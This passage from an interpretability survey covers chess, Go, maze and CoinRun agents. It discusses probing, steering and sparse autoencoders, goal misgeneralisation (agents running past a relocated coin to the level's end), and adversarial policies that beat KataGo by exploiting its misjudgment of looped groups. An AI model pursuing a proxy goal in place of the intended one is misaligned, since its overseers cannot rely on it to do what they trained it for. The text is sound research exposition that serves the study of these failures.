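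Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece, such as a rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same with the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is strong evidence for look-ahead because a general disturbance would not depend on which piece was going to move.

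The choice of puzzles limits how far the result applies. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted puzzles by which moves share a landing square and found that the head in layer 12 matters most in this kind of sacrifice. The landing square of the fifth move also affected Leela's choice in most of the patterns tested, but the evidence for the seventh was weaker.

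Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, but Cruz also tested puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, so it seems to consider both. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. For example, the network might have learned that a certain kind of sacrifice works when a rook can reach a certain square, and it might store that fact in the activations for that square without working through the moves in order.

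### Solutions that Leela finds and drops

Leela does not always play the move that its look-ahead supports. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer into the network's output head to see which move it would choose if the later layers added nothing. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the output head chose the correct move from an earlier layer's activations but not from the final layer's. Patching and ablation showed the same pattern of look-ahead in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.

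Leela's final choice was a quiet move in 68.3% of these puzzles, whereas most of the correct moves were checks or captures. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers were overriding the solution by favoring safe moves. To test this, they used gradients to find a direction that changes how strongly the policy favors moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and steered against such moves in layer 13. The share of 10,000 ordinary puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than with random vectors. Leela also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles with the same setting, which the researchers had chosen without using those puzzles.

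The steering clearly has an effect, but it may do more than remove an override. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no correct answer to override. Since puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, checks or captures, a general push towards aggressive moves would also raise the score. Sandmann and colleagues tested steering on only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela.

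In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gave a higher value to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move its policy head ranked highest. The two heads can therefore rank moves differently even though they share hidden layers.

### Units with several meanings

Many channels in the maze and Sokoban networks had a fairly clear meaning. In other networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions.

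Suppose a robot's network has only two units for three features: "low battery", "can ahead" and "person nearby". It could give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. For each feature, a later unit computes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. When only the battery is low, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, as they should be. If there is also a can ahead, the activations become (0.5, 0.87) and the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. This works well if the features rarely occur together. The first unit has no single correct label, because all three features change its activation.

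A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features. It is a second network, trained to reproduce the activations z of the network under study:

f = ReLU(Wz + b)

ẑ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Each fᵢ is the strength of one feature and dᵢ is its direction, while c is a constant offset. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

with the length of each dᵢ held fixed. The second term keeps most features at zero for any given input. Lange and Riedmiller's autoencoder compressed each image into a few numbers, but a sparse autoencoder usually has more features than there are activations, of which only a few are active at once. In the robot example, it could have three features for the two units. Researchers can then strengthen or remove a single feature by moving the activations along its direction.

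The survey by Barez and colleagues lists several problems with sparse autoencoders: some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some split up or absorb one another. The features can also differ between training runs, so they still need testing like any others.

Demircan and colleagues (2025) used the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave the language model Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement learning tasks as text. Its weights did not change during the tasks, so it had to learn from the outcomes recorded in the prompt. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found features that closely matched TD errors, although the model had originally been trained to predict the next token. When they intervened on these features, the results indicated that the features help compute TD errors and action values.

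A feature like this is easiest to mislabel at the start of a task, when all the values are still zero and the TD error r + γV(s′) − V(s) equals the reward. A feature that only detects rewards would then have the same activations. The two differ later, when a fully expected reward of 1 produces a TD error of 0.

### Steering robots

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried similar edits on models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. These models learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards. The researchers worked with single units instead of sparse autoencoders, which need a lot of data to train. Each unit adds a fixed vector to the network's activity, and they labelled each unit by the words its vector makes more likely. They chose groups of units whose words related to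 a concept such as "slow", and held their activations at a constant value.

In simulation, steering with the "fast" units made the arm move 27.73% further on average than steering with the "slow" units. On a real arm, with ten runs per condition, the "low" units made the arm carry a toy closer to the table, and the "slow" units made the model's proposed movements smaller. The "high" and "fast" units made little difference, which the researchers suggest may be because the model already represents its normal movements as high and fast. Randomly chosen units also had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than steering.

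In the speed test on the real arm, the robot carried out only the unsteered actions, and the researchers calculated what the steered model would have done at each point. The test shows that steering changes the proposed movements, but it doesn't show that the robot could finish the task at the slower speed. Häon and colleagues also found that a unit's meaning can change between models and tasks, so a unit for "up" in one setting may do something else in another.

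### Abnormal activations and tidy cases

An edit can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose the robot's "low battery" unit never goes above 2 in normal use and has only a slight influence on its choices. Setting it to 20 might send the robot to the charger anyway, because a signal that large outweighs the others. The value of 5.5 in the maze experiment raises this concern, since Mini and colleagues tuned it by hand on one maze. The best setting in the Leela study added a vector half as long as the average activation vector in the same layer, which is also a large change.

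Patching partly answers this objection, because the new activations come from a real input. But the combination can still be abnormal if one square's activations come from a different board than the rest. The ablation in the 2025 Sokoban study lets the network recompute the erased channels, which keeps their activations closer to those in training than holding them at zero would. Testing random vectors of equal length does not resolve the objection, because one vector can move the activations further from their usual range than another of the same length.

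Ablation can also miss a feature that the network uses. If 11 channels all track the cheese, removing one may change little because the other 10 still carry the information.

The three game networks are also unusually convenient to study because their activations are arranged in a grid that matches the board or maze, so researchers know where to look for a goal or a future move. The 512 units in DQN's last hidden layer have no such arrangement. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Leela is not a toy example, since its developers built it to win at chess.

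The tests on these three networks mostly measured moves rather than predicted values. Taufeeque and colleagues think the Sokoban agent's value output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. One could test this by writing a longer route into those channels and checking whether the predicted value falls.

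## Testing agents in changed environments

Researchers can also test a label by changing the environment instead of the network's activations. If two things always occurred together in training, researchers can build a situation that separates them and see which one the agent follows. For example, they can drain the can-collecting robot's battery right beside its charger.

Training rewards cannot show which of two goals an agent has learned if the goals always coincide in training. Suppose a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level. A reward for touching the coin and a hypothetical reward for reaching the end would be equal at every step of every training level, so they would produce the same returns and the same TD errors. A network that tracks either reward fits the training data equally well, and which one it learns depends on which is easier for it.

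### Breakout with small changes

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, an actor-critic method, on ordinary Breakout and tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own program, which learns cause-and-effect rules between objects and uses them to plan. The table gives average scores and their spread.

| | Paddle a few pixels higher | Wall in the middle of the screen | Bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit |
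|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, image only | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 6.83 ± 5.02 |
| A3C, image and object labels | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 6.88 ± 6.19 |
| Schema Network | 41.42 ± 6.29 | 35.22 ± 12.23 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |

A person would hardly notice the higher paddle, so A3C's low score suggests that its features depended on the paddle's exact position. But the paper gives no A3C score for the unaltered game, so we can't tell how much the change lowered A3C's score. A3C had also trained for only 200,000 frames, compared with DQN's 50 million, and its scores are averages of the best two of five runs.

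In another test, Kansky and colleagues trained the Schema Network and A3C until they stopped improving. Bricks of six colours gave a reward of 1, and bricks of two other colours, scattered at random, gave −1. The researchers then put all the positive bricks on one side and all the negative ones on the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.77 points. A3C showed no preference for either side, averaging −3.80 from images alone and 1.55 with object labels.

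They concluded that A3C had not learned which colours cause which rewards. However, the colours were mixed in training, so aiming at one side gained little. A3C may have represented the colours without learning to use them to aim. Comparing its value estimates for a ball approaching each side would have tested this.

### Agents that run past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports on agents that kept their skills in a changed environment but used them for the wrong purpose. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. The researchers trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it and continued to the end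 of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent earns little reward in the new environment because it competently pursues a different goal. An agent that falls into the first pit has a capability failure instead. To make the distinction precise, they ask which of two explanations makes the agent's path τ more probable. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and

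Σ p(τ | R) η(R) > Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The left side is the probability that an agent pursuing a goal R would take this path, averaged over possible goals weighted by their prior probabilities η(R). The right side is the same average for "devices" d, which are fixed rules for reacting to an observation.

They applied this calculation to scripted paths in a grid world. A path to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent with a goal, while a mostly random path that imitated a capability failure had a 7% probability. The calculation is intractable for games like CoinRun, so the diagnosis there relies on watching what the agent does.

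Counting collected coins can mislead, because many lie on the agent's route anyway. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in an agent trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Such an agent may still represent the cheese, since Mini and colleagues found channels that track it in a maze network with a similar tendency.

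Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats the comparison in smaller mazes without dead ends. It plots each agent's preference against its capability, because even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out.

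In a game with keys and chests, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in its inventory display. "A key that opens a chest" would therefore be a poor label for whatever the agent was tracking.

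### How much variation is enough

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the CoinRun agent became much better at pursuing it, and adding more such levels helped further. In these levels, running past the coin delays or forfeits the reward, so the training errors differ between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of the level, and it then collected coins anywhere in the level. The maze agent needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, with region sizes from 1 to 16. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. How much variation is needed therefore depends on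 the task, and perhaps on how useful the shortcut remains.

### A policy and a value function that disagree

The CoinRun agent's policy and value function learned different things, even though they shared convolutional layers. Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no significant difference at any stage of a level, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere.

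They then made the end wall permeable. The value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent that followed its value function would have stopped there, but this one walked through the wall each of the 114 times it got there. Its policy was to move right, even though its value function favored reaching the wall. Neither depended much on the coin, and attributing a single goal to the agent would have missed the difference between them.

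### The diversity hypothesis

A similar CoinRun network did have a feature for coins. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent for about 2 billion steps and looked for combinations of channels that strongly affected its value output. In the third of five convolutional layers, they found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws. At one point, the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98%.

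The label "coin" is still incomplete, because the feature also responded to a white square in the corner of the screen that indicates the agent's speed. Ordinary levels don't determine how much the coin should count, since coins and long walls both appear at the end. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, the value should rise by 2 points there. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

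To check another feature's label, the researchers edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use the buzzsaw feature. The agent then died on a buzzsaw in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. The original agent died on buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels when they were invisible. The edited agent died on them less often than that, so the network had other ways of detecting them.

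Hilton and colleagues noticed that the clearest features were for objects, and that CoinRun levels differ in how objects are arranged. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually forms features people can understand at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They reasoned that a network trained on few game levels can memorise accidental details, whereas one trained on many has to find features that generalise. They did not claim that variety is always enough, since a feature must also be relevant to the task.

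They tested the idea by training networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated how consistently each network's features picked out the same objects, and whether the features' effects on the value made sense.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable, average | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
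| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. One network trained on 100 levels had apparently used objects in the background to memorise how long each level takes. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, had found similar memorisation in agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels. These agents played the early levels competently but learned almost nothing about levels in general.

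The trend is large, but the ratings are rough. One of the two researchers rated the 100-level network at 52.5% and the other rated it at 8.75%. They could partly guess the number of training levels from the value graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They also marked features down for relying on background objects, so the score partly measures memorisation. Hilton and colleagues still considered the hypothesis "highly unproven".

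Later evidence supports the diversity hypothesis only indirectly. Mini and colleagues found interpretable channels in a network trained on varied mazes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders revealed no interpretable features in the Sokoban agent beyond those already present in single channels. Neither study varied the number of training levels, so neither tests the hypothesis. The relocated-coin experiment shows a limit of diversity. Training on 100,000 different levels did not teach the agent to pursue the coin, because the coin's position never varied.

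### Groups that form a loop in Go

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it, called its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, usually because it encloses two separate spaces, called eyes, that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. Judging which groups are alive is a basic skill in the game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that strong Go programs misjudge some groups of stones that form a large loop. They trained an opponent to exploit the mistakes of KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until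 one move before it lost the looped group.

In a comment on the post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested why the network misjudges groups that form a loop. A convolutional layer passes information only between nearby points, so a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. In a chain with 3 liberties, the total stops at 3, but in a loop it can go round again and reach 6, then 9, so the group looks safer than it is. Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening. The simple method works in over 99.9% of cases, which leaves little pressure to learn a better one.

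The mistake does not require convolution. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points in a single layer. The program lost 78% of its games to an opponent that exploited the same weakness. A transformer might still learn to count in a similar way, so this result does not rule out Wu's account of the counting.

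KataGo began training on looped positions in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of its self-play games. The original opponent then won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used little search. But after further training, the opponent won 47% of games against the same network using a much deeper search. Tseng and colleagues found that a May 2024 network still lost 56% of its games to a newly adapted opponent.

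They also alternated between training the program and training its opponent for nine rounds. The final program beat the earlier opponents, but a new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of its games. The new opponent won only 4% when the program searched eight times as much. The loops differed in ways that people find minor, but the program's representations did not seem to carry over smoothly from one to another. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the problem is "still unsolved".

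"Living group" is therefore a good label for what KataGo tracks in ordinary positions, but it is misleading for groups that form loops. The network may combine local signs of life that are nearly always right. Retraining seems to have corrected many of its errors without teaching it a fully general rule.

Tseng and colleagues go further and write that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)", but the network's activations complicate this claim. Wang, Gleave and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which broke the loop in one of them. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26, and retraining changed the same channels in a similar way. The network therefore responds to the break, though those channels might encode its mistaken evaluation of the group rather than the shape. Patching their activations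 from one position into the other would help show what they do.

### Representation, readout or reward

An agent may ignore a coin because its hidden layers do not represent it or because its output layers do not use it. A flawed reward can also cause an agent to behave badly, as with the Ms. Pac-Man agents that received no penalty when a ghost caught them. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could earn the reward by learning to reach either one.

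The rule for choosing actions can cause failures too. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents for 8 million steps on games from the collection that includes CoinRun. Keshari then tested the same weights on new levels, both by sampling each action from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action.

| Game | Random play | Actions drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
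|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the agent appears competent when it samples its actions but scores worse than random play when it always takes its top action, although its features for any given screen are identical in both tests. One possible reason is that an agent that always takes its top action can repeat the same mistake forever, while random variation eventually frees it. Keshari did not isolate this cause, but did rule out the simpler explanation that the probability of a good move is split among several of the game's 15 actions that have the same effect. Adding up the probabilities of these equivalent actions before choosing did not raise the Miner score above random play.

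The Heist result looks more like a failure to learn, since neither rule beat random play on new levels. Longer training raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not improve the score on new levels. The agent had memorised something, but the scores do not show whether it did so in the hidden layers or the output.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses scores to distinguish an agent that has learned the wrong goal from one that lacks skill. During training, the cheese is usually in one corner of the maze, and the researchers measure how well the agent would have done if the corner had been the goal. An agent that scores badly on the cheese but well on the corner can navigate. The training method relies on regret, which is the best possible return in a maze minus the agent's return. If walls make the cheese unreachable,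 the best possible return is zero, so the agent's regret is also zero.

Measuring both goals still does not separate the effects of the hidden layers from those of the output layers. The freezing test suggested earlier for DQN could do this for the CoinRun agent by keeping its hidden layers fixed and training new output layers on levels with relocated coins. If the agent then collected more coins than one with untrained hidden layers, the original training must have made information about the coin easier to use.
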